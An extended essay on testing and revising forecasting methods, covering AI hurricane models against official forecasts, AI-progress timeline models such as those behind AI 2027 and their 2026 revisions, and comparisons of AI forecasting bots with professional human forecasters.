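DeepMind's model began running live in June 2025, during the first hurricane season in which the National Hurricane Center used AI-based weather models in its real-time work. Wallace Hogsett, then the center's science officer, explains in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the center and its partners tested the models before using them for any decision. Forecasters then brought the models into official forecasts during the season as they gained experience with them.

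Forecasters began using the AI model while they were still testing it. This was fast, since new models usually take years to refine, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). It was less risky than it sounds because forecasters treated the model as one more source and could ignore it.

The table compares the average error of DeepMind's model in 2025 with the official forecast's, calculated from the center's figures. A minus sign means the model's error was smaller.

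| Time ahead | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic intensity | Eastern Pacific intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | −4% | +2% | +16% | +17% |
| 24 hours | −15% | +1% | +1% | +9% |
| 48 hours | −16% | −6% | −6% | +12% |
| 72 hours | −18% | −14% | 0% | +23% |
| 96 hours | −2% | −27% | +1% | +10% |
| 120 hours | +3% | −22% | +7% | +18% |

The model predicted storm tracks clearly better than the forecasters did, though at different ranges in the two oceans. On intensity, it was no better than the forecasters in the Atlantic and worse in the eastern Pacific. The 2025 track results don't fit Hogsett's statement that the official forecast surpasses any individual model over many storms, though it may hold over several seasons.

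Some of these figures rest on little evidence. The five-day comparison for the Atlantic uses 59 forecasts from at most 11 storms, many of them issued six hours apart, so the 3% difference means almost nothing.

A bigger difficulty is that forecasters could see DeepMind's output while writing the official forecast, so the table doesn't compare a method without AI to one with it. Comparing the 2024 and 2025 seasons doesn't solve this, because the storms were different. Official Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024 (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*) and none in 2025, but that doesn't show that AI didn't help.

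Alet and colleagues got a better estimate from a simulation. They combined the AI model with slightly modified versions of the center's consensus forecasts, using weights set using 2022 storms, and compared the results with the consensus alone on the same later storms. The combination reduced track errors by 28% on average and intensity errors by 6%.

The 2026 season tested DeepMind's model on new storms. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, reported the results up to September 6 in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The model beat the official five-day track forecasts by as much as 30% across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. It only matched the official forecasts on intensity, where HCCA, the center's corrected consensus, did best.

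The 30% may mostly reflect Pacific storms, which probably dominated the sample because no Atlantic hurricane formed until October. The Pacific is also where the model had its long-range advantage in 2025. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports from preliminary figures that the model was still ahead in forecasting storm tracks by mid-October. Three days ahead, the model had also predicted the time of Hurricane Isaias's landfall in Florida to within a few hours, while the main physics-based ensembles were a day or more late and too far west. That was an impressive forecast, but it concerned only one storm.

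The people who test the model partly overlap with those who built it. Cangialosi and Martinez, who worked on the center's verification reports, also co-authored the Nature paper. However, DeepMind published its forecasts before the storms arrived, which makes it hard for anyone to make the results look better than they were.

The center also aims for consistency, because officials who order evacuations need forecasts that don't reverse every six hours. Its forecasters therefore change their forecasts gradually and accept some loss of accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track had a smaller average error than the official one but shifted much more between forecasts. Forecasters should decide what a method is for before testing it, or they may later choose whichever measure favours the method they like.

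### How a good test result can mislead

One common mistake is to test a change on the cases that inspired it. In 2025 the European centre's AI model predicted storm tracks better than the official forecasts but showed essentially no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Its developers knew it badly underestimated strong storms. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) presents a remedy, and Lowry reports that it cut the intensity error to a third in a test on 2025 storms. This is good evidence that the correction fixes the known fault, but the developers already knew how the model had failed that year, so later storms will be a fairer test.

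Trying many changes causes a similar problem, even if nobody tunes them. Suppose a forecaster tests 20 useless changes on 100 questions each. If the results are independent, the best change will appear to improve the score by about 0.028, and there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly better. Testing the winner on 100 new questions removes this bias, because its expected gain there is zero. DeepMind's second season matters because the best of a dozen models in one year may have been partly lucky, and luck would not make it more likely to lead again.

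Forecasters can also fool themselves by checking results too often. Someone who checks after every 10 questions and stops at the first significant difference will wrongly find one about 19% of the time by question 100, instead of 5% with a single check. Choosing in advance when to decide prevents this.

A change in how forecasts are measured can look like a change in skill. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* warns that its reports since 1968 used the procedures of their time, which often differed. The baseline, CLIPER5, also has two versions. The one that starts from storm positions reconstructed after the season has much smaller errors, so using it would make the official forecasts look less skilful. Forecasters who move between tournaments face a simpler version of this problem, since some contests, like the Good Judgment Project's, use a scale that doubles the ordinary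 Brier score.

Leaving out cases can also distort a comparison. The center scores models only on forecasts that all of them made, which is usually fair. But one of the paper's referees pointed out that this favors cautious models, which miss many storms and predict the rest well, because the missed storms are left out of the comparison. Counting how many storms each model detected would reveal this problem.

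The hardest problem is that the future may differ from the past, which even a flawless hindcast can't rule out. In *Can AI models reliably forecast extreme weather events?*, Nath and Palmer (2026) call for more rigorous tests before public agencies widely adopt AI models. Their concern is reasonable even after DeepMind's two good seasons, because the most dangerous events are rare and a model trained on past storms may fail on one unlike any of them. The 2025 Atlantic season had 23 episodes of rapid strengthening, an unusually high share of the forecasts, but that is still a small sample for judging how well a model predicts them.

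### What forecasters can borrow

Weather services learn the outcomes of their forecasts within days, study an atmosphere whose physics doesn't change, and share decades of observations. A political forecaster has none of these advantages. Voters and governments change their behaviour, sometimes in response to forecasts, and each question may be unique.

Baselines are still useful under these conditions. Alongside each forecast, the forecaster can take a minute to record a base rate or the probability implied by no change. After a year of poor scores, the forecaster can compare them with the baseline's scores to see whether that year's questions were harder to forecast.

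Hindcasts work for mechanical rules, such as a new weight, a recalibration or a different value of $m$ in the shrinkage formula. The forecaster can choose the rule using the older half of their saved forecasts and test it on the newer half. They can't fairly retest a change in judgment on questions whose outcomes they remember. (AI models that have read about past events have the same problem.)

Running both methods side by side on the same questions is the most useful step to keep. This is easy with mechanical rules but harder when one person has to make two judgments, because the first influences the second. Two colleagues could each use one method and swap halfway through, so that the difference in their skill doesn't decide the result. Tossing a coin to choose one method for each question would also keep the judgments separate, but it would take about ten times as many questions in total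 because the two methods would no longer be compared on the same ones.

Most forecasters won't collect enough results to identify a small improvement, but they can still benefit from one by averaging the old and new methods' forecasts. In the example at the start of this section, the forecasts are typically 19 points apart, so the averaged forecast scores about 0.009 better than the mean of the two methods' scores. If one method is truly better by 0.01, that mean is only 0.005 worse than the better method's score. The averaged forecast therefore beats the better method by about 0.004, and the forecaster doesn't need to know which method that is.

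At the same distance apart, an equal average of the two methods is less accurate than the old method alone if the new one is worse by more than about 0.018. A forecaster with 100 questions a year would usually need about five years to detect a difference that large, so it is prudent to give an untested method less than half the weight at first and to save both sets of forecasts for later scoring.

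## Revising methods for forecasting AI progress

People who forecast AI progress can rarely test a method the way a weather service does, by comparing many forecasts with what happened. The questions they care about most, such as when AI will be able to do all the work of AI researchers, have not resolved, and each will resolve only once. Forecasters therefore have to judge their methods on nearer questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, and a method that does well on those may still fail on the distant ones.

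Their measures also become less reliable over time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in early 2025 that experienced programmers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools. It began a larger experiment that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing, so the measured speedup is probably too low. Some who did take part ran several AI agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably tell how long each task had taken.

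Another common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. It depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon for easy-to-check software tasks at around 20 times that for METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about 4, and could recognise the mistake because an earlier post had stated that estimate.

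AI may also be speeding up AI research. If it is, past years are a poor reference class for future ones, and forecasters have to estimate an effect that hardly appears in the older data.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and when a developer could afford it. Her median date was 2050. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she came close on spending and on the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year when the real figure was about 200%. Efficiency therefore tripled each year instead of growing 1.3-fold, and after five years the forecast would be too low by a factor of

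$$\left(\frac{3}{1.3}\right)^5\approx 65$$

Cotra had written at the time that she had done very little research on this input. The model's structure held up better than the number. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Tom Davidson's later model, from the same family, originally gave 2040 but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with up-to-date inputs.

Good general forecasters made a similar mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about AI and other risks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Four of the AI questions have since resolved, three about benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% probability, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of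 reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year.

The forecasts for 2025 alone were much better. The AI Digest, an online publication, asked 421 people, mostly early-career AI professionals, to predict the values of several measures at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the results with the organisers.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
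|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software faults | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
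| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Based on the forecasters' written reasons, Epoch AI suspects that many of them ignored the existing trend and expected companies not to disclose a high score in hacking.

The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, for two reasons. The survey's starting figure was out of date and too low by a factor of 1.36, since the companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold, while the forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's starting figure, which accounts for the other factor of 1.4. Checking the starting figure takes a few minutes and would have removed about half the error, measured in logarithms, but the growth rate was much harder to get right.

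People who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted faster gains on benchmarks, but they were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later. A year of benchmark results therefore does little to show whose long-range forecast to trust.

Most of the errors about technology and revenue were underestimates of progress, while the survey overestimated public concern. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) sees a related pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, whose technical predictions mostly held up while its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. But a rule of always expecting faster technical progress than seems natural would have failed on SWE-bench and on Kokotajlo's next scenario.

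### From AI 2027 to a new model

In April 2025 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate first coding and then AI research during 2027. The group also published a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers can, much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended METR's time-horizon trend to the length that the forecasters judged sufficient for a superhuman coder.

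The model gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then all the doublings there could ever be take

$$4.5\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=\frac{4.5}{0.1}=45\text{ months}$$

and the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or a fraction of a second. A pseudonymous physicist, titotal, objected that current abilities therefore hardly mattered to the result, and that neither theory nor past data justified the curve. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends its general shape. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so to get there in finite time, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. This is a reasonable argument for a curve that eventually bends upwards. It gives no reason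 to think that the bend has begun, or that 10% is the right figure.

The critic titotal was right about the code, which miscalculated how much AI would speed up research. Fixing this moved the median date nine months later. A second critic, Peter Johnson, found other problems. With co-author Eli Lifland's settings, these corrections and some smaller fixes moved the time-horizon version's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The group paid each critic $500.

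The forecasters also conceded that they hadn't compared the model with past data before publishing it. Such a hindcast would probably have exposed the bug, because the bug caused most of the mismatch between the model and past data that titotal noticed.

In December 2025 the group replaced the model with one that simulates computing power, human labour, AI's help with coding, and "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them). Its main milestones are the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, and the superhuman AI researcher, which makes the human researchers unnecessary too. The new model's forecast for full automation of coding is three to five years later than the old model's. Most of the difference came from changes to the modelling, especially a smaller assumed speedup of research before coding is fully automated, and less came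 from new evidence about AI.

Lifland then adjusted the model's median of late 2030 to mid-2032 for his own forecast, mainly to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. He had made a similar allowance with the old model, and it had looked wise. Kokotajlo felt that automated coders were less than five years away, but mostly deferred to the model.

### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* contained many numerical predictions, so the group could grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places 24 months after publication would happen after 37 months. By July 2026, newer data had raised the estimate to about 75% of the predicted pace, which shortens the 37 months to 32.

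The 65% depends on some debatable choices. It is an average over categories of prediction, and averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, with a median of 84%. Progress on coding time horizons was 0.66 times as fast as the curve published with the scenario, but that curve contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the curve the model should have produced. SWE-bench scores rose much more slowly than predicted, while OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

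This kind of grading is useful because it turns one distant forecast into dozens of near-term ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo used the pace of progress as another way to estimate dates. This method works only if the pace stays roughly constant, but the pace might change if AI speeds up its own development, as in the scenario.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved the dates earlier again. The forecasters switched to a new version of METR's time-horizon data, added recent models, and shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Those changes came largely from data, but Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes $\log_2 3\approx 1.6$ doublings, or over six months at four months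 per doubling. If the trend held steady, about a third of the 18-month change in his median would therefore come from his judgment of one model.

| Forecast made | Main change to the method | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New simulation model | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | New time-horizon data, lower requirement | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
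| August 2026 | Coding speedup and revenue added | November 2027 | January 2030 |

### Three methods that agreed

By August the forecasters had lost some faith in time horizons. Nobody knew what horizon would be enough to replace a coding staff, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other methods for estimating when automated coding will arrive. One extrapolates revenue and the other coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Each author chose weights for the three methods, and the model combined the results.

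The authors liked uplift best, and their simplest version of it needs only three inputs. No help from AI means an uplift of 1, so they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at full automation. The excess over 1 has to grow 19-fold, so the time remaining is

$$5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}=5\times 4.25\approx 21\text{ months}$$

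which gives May 2028. The first two inputs matter a great deal, as the same formula shows with other figures from the evidence that the authors discuss.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
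| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

The low values, 1.04 and 1.2, come from METR's programming experiment, which was probably biased downwards. The value of 4 is the average answer in an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026. Seven months earlier, staff had estimated their uplift at 1.25, so the excess over 1 had grown 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The paper uses a longer doubling time of 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was above the long-term trend.

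Employees may well exaggerate, but exaggeration by a constant factor would not change the doubling time. If the true excess were always a third of the reported one, it would still have risen 12-fold, from 0.08 to 1. The exaggeration would change the starting point, however. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size, wording and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey, so Kokotajlo had good grounds for choosing 2 over 4.

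The combined revenue of AI companies can grow faster each year even if no company's growth rate rises, because the faster-growing companies make up more of the total. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. This acceleration may partly reflect Anthropic's rising share of the total, since OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another earns $2 billion and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.6-fold in the first year and 5.9-fold in the second.

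All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors took as a somewhat encouraging sign. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had agreed independently, and this made him slightly more confident. He had not worked out the answers in advance, but he had chosen the inputs to all three, and someone who already expects automated coders around 2028 may find the inputs that lead to that date the most natural. The authors acknowledged that this might have happened without their noticing. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before settling on his own inputs for uplift.

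Averaging methods that share their errors does little to improve a forecast. The differences between the three authors' forecasts are a better guide to how uncertain the answer was. Using the same model, they arrived at medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Kokotajlo also counted the grading of *AI 2027* as a fourth method that agreed with the others, but the grades drew on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue.

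A further weakness, which turned out to matter most, was that all three methods fed into the same simulation of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. They differed only in how they estimated when that automation would happen, so their agreement could not show whether the simulation was right.

### The November surprise

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including results from unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

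The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

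The AI Futures Project converted these findings into a speedup of 1.7x due to AI. The arithmetic is roughly 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, which is 0.72, added to 1. Other estimates in METR's range give quite different answers:

| Basis of the estimate | Overall speedup | Part due to AI, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x | 1.3x |
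| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9x | 1.7x |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9x | 2.5x |

In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7x or more by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's report within five days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028.

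*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup for the researchers themselves, because progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, and AI has sped up only the algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast for the total to double, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If we simply assume that labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold improvement takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster. Cotra roughly estimates today's speedup in labour at 10x, and Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12x.

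If coding uplift is also around 10, the August formula gives about 5 months instead of 21. Coding is only part of research, so the two uplift figures are not interchangeable, but the comparison suggests that an uplift of 2 was too low for Anthropic. Kokotajlo may have discounted the staff survey too heavily, though some discount was reasonable given what METR had said about such surveys.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in both the model's parameters and its structure but reached no strong conclusion. Their results contain two clues. In the simulations that match METR's figure, AI typically has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, a higher level than their simpler extrapolation assumes. Each extra point on the capabilities index must also have added more to research speed recently than earlier points did.

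The December 2025 rebuild lowered the speedup expected before full automation, but the speedup then came in higher than the model predicted. The authors estimate that METR's figure is 5 months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. The older forecast was therefore closer on AI-driven acceleration, although its model had a bug in exactly that calculation, which was still right to fix.

### Filtering the simulations

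Lifland and colleagues brought the new figure into their forecast by keeping the old model and discarding the simulations that did not match the figure. If 4% of 10,000 simulations reach a speedup of 1.7x by November 2026, at most 400 remain, and the new forecast comes from those. An advantage of this method is that it uses assumptions they had fixed in advance. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the remaining simulations is February 2027.

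Filtering treats the measurement as nearly certain, but METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3x or 3x. Suppose, to simplify, that 96% of the simulations have a true speedup of about 1.2x and 4% have 1.7x, and that METR's evidence is five times as likely if the truth is 1.7x. The odds for the 1.7x group are then 4 × 5 to 96, a probability of 17%, whereas a strict filter would make it 100%. The evidence would need to be 24 times as likely under the faster speedup to raise the probability even to 50%.

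METR's unpublished evidence may be that strong, but outsiders can't check it. The model may also have been wrong in a way that no choice of parameters can fix. If so, the surviving simulations reached 1.7x for the wrong reasons, and their later dates mean little.

The authors didn't rely on filtering alone. They also tried several simple extrapolations:

| Approach | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
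|---|---|
| Simulations matching a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Steady growth in AI's research taste at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research speedup per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour speedup | Mid-2028 |

When they also required the simulations to have a speedup of only 1.2x in May 2026, the filtered dates became later. Most of these methods rely on Anthropic's data, and they chose this set of methods after seeing METR's result, so the methods are no more independent than the three that agreed in August.

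### Learning or following the latest figure

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that nobody should have needed METR's report to see the acceleration, and that anyone who changed their view greatly because of it had been mistaken before. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that in August the company had publicly described AI's effect on its research as significant, but not yet a factor of two. The central estimate in the private version was just below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

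So some of this evidence was available before November, though it is easier to pick out in hindsight. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows these questions closely, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Mowshowitz had been warning of rapid progress, but he gave no number, so his warning is much harder to score than Greenblatt's range or Kokotajlo's 4%.

In December 2025 the group moved its dates later, and in April, August and November 2026 it moved them earlier. This change of direction doesn't prove that the group was overreacting to news. If each change were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time. It would be stranger if a forecaster never revised a forecast after a result with a probability below 4%.

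In November, however, the forecasters mostly updated their views rather than improving their method. They learned that AI was probably speeding up research more than they had thought, but they had not yet found which assumption had misled them, so it could mislead them again. They also responded quickly, which adds to this concern, and they warned readers that the modelling might contain errors. Their decision to expect a superhuman researcher in 2027 is reasonable if METR's estimate is about right, but much less secure if the figure for all developers, 1.4x, is the better guide. METR suggests that the gap between these figures may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

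These forecasts can soon be tested. The filtered simulations give an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of February 2027, while the extrapolation of self-reports points to mid-2028. The milestone has changed from the superhuman coder to the automated coder and now the superhuman researcher, so comparing the forecasts fairly requires scoring each one against its original definition. All the recent forecasts assume that development continues as fast as technology allows. If governments or companies slow it down, much of the record will be impossible to score.

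### Steady or accelerating?

Forecasters can make some progress on choosing a trend without waiting for these milestones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest results, measured its errors on later ones, then added one more result and repeated. The main score was the error over the following six months.

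The slowest candidate was a straight line, meaning steady progress. Another used two lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A third was a line that could bend once. The other five were smooth curves with increasing acceleration, the steepest of which reaches infinity on a finite date.

On three of four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast. A single line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on those conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

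The comparison is good evidence that a steady trend since 2023 is the wrong baseline for programming and mathematics, but it is less useful for choosing among the faster curves, because several did almost equally well. Small differences at six months can become large later. If a straight line and a quadratic curve start with the same level and slope and are one point apart after six months, they will be 16 points apart after two years and 100 after five. The curves also have different implications for the kind of progress to expect. Two straight lines imply that progress is steady again at a higher speed, while the steepest curve implies an explosion.

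Hindsight may also have helped the winner. Epoch AI already knew which models had improved quickly when it decided to fit a separate line to reasoning models. A forecaster in mid-2024 had no reasoning models to fit a line to, and might not have thought to divide models this way.

The two-line result also affects how to interpret METR's estimate. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, about six months before the first reasoning models. Suppose progress became 2.5 times as fast in September 2024 and has been steady since. The average rate over the 19-month baseline would be about twice the old one, so progress after October 2025 would look 1.2 times as fast as the baseline, even with no new acceleration. The one-off jump in scores that Epoch AI found when reasoning models appeared would have the opposite effect, because it would raise the baseline. A 1.2x effect could explain part of the 1.4x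 for all developers, but it falls well short of the 1.9x for Anthropic. Forecasters can distinguish a new acceleration from the one in 2024 by dropping the months before September 2024 from the baseline and recording, before the next models come out, what score each trend implies for them.

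## Improving AI systems that forecast

An AI forecasting system combines a language model with a scaffold, the program that runs searches, has the model forecast repeatedly, and combines and adjusts the results. Developers can change one part and rerun the system on a thousand old questions overnight. Human forecasters can't retest themselves this way because they remember how the old questions turned out. AI developers should therefore be able to identify good methods much faster than human forecasters can. Their systems have improved quickly, but the developers' conclusions about which methods work are less reliable, and two of the most practical ones failed their first retest.

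### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular tournaments for AI forecasters, or bots, and compares a team of the ten best with a team of ten professional forecasters. To score a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

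| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Probability the bots gave to the outcome, compared with the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% less |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% less |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% less |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 18% less |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% less |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% less |

In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus could rule out luck as the explanation for the professionals' lead over the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that it could no longer do so by summer 2026 (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer.

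The comparison is mostly fair. Metaculus chooses the ten bots by their scores on other questions, so a bot can't join the team through luck on the shared questions. The professionals get three days and can discuss each question, while the bots answer in the last 90 minutes without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Answering late may give the bots slightly fresher news. The samples are small. In spring 2026 the teams shared 99 questions, and Metaculus gives a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been somewhat better.

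In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports this first win by an AI. AI systems had already held five of the top ten places in August, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that such systems couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. Winning a large contest usually takes luck as well as skill, so the result is better evidence that AI systems are among the top forecasters than that they are the best of them.

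The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

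Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters on ForecastBench answered in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. The institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions, and it agrees that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. The Good Judgment Project's experiments found that teams beat individuals, so the 2024 scores probably understate how well superforecasters can forecast together.

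Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. The forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received with the questions. Copying is a sensible way to get a good score, but it doesn't help anyone who can look up the price. Copying can't explain the results on the data-series questions, which have no market price and on which AI systems matched superforecasters earlier.

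Some of Good Judgment's counterevidence is weak. The company reports that before the US Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but if the market was at 92%, their Brier score on that question was better by less than 0.01. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus's finding that professionals beat bots by a large margin, which was true until 2026.

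The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but its results don't seem to be out yet. Until they are, the Metaculus comparison is better evidence, because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots at about the same time. It suggests that the best AI systems are now about as good as a professional team on questions that resolve within a few months.

### Which parts of a system matter

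A developer can change the model, how it searches, the prompt, the number of forecasts, how the scaffold combines them, and the final adjustment. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these changes on Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), a set of 1,417 questions from late 2025. The last row of the table comes from Metaculus's analysis of bots in early 2025, so its figure is not directly comparable with the others.

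| Change | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Gemini 3.0 Pro, with the same research and prompt | 0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 does its own research instead of reading prepared summaries | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro does its own research instead of reading the summaries | −0.002 |
| Detailed forecasting advice for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reads the summaries | 0.012 |
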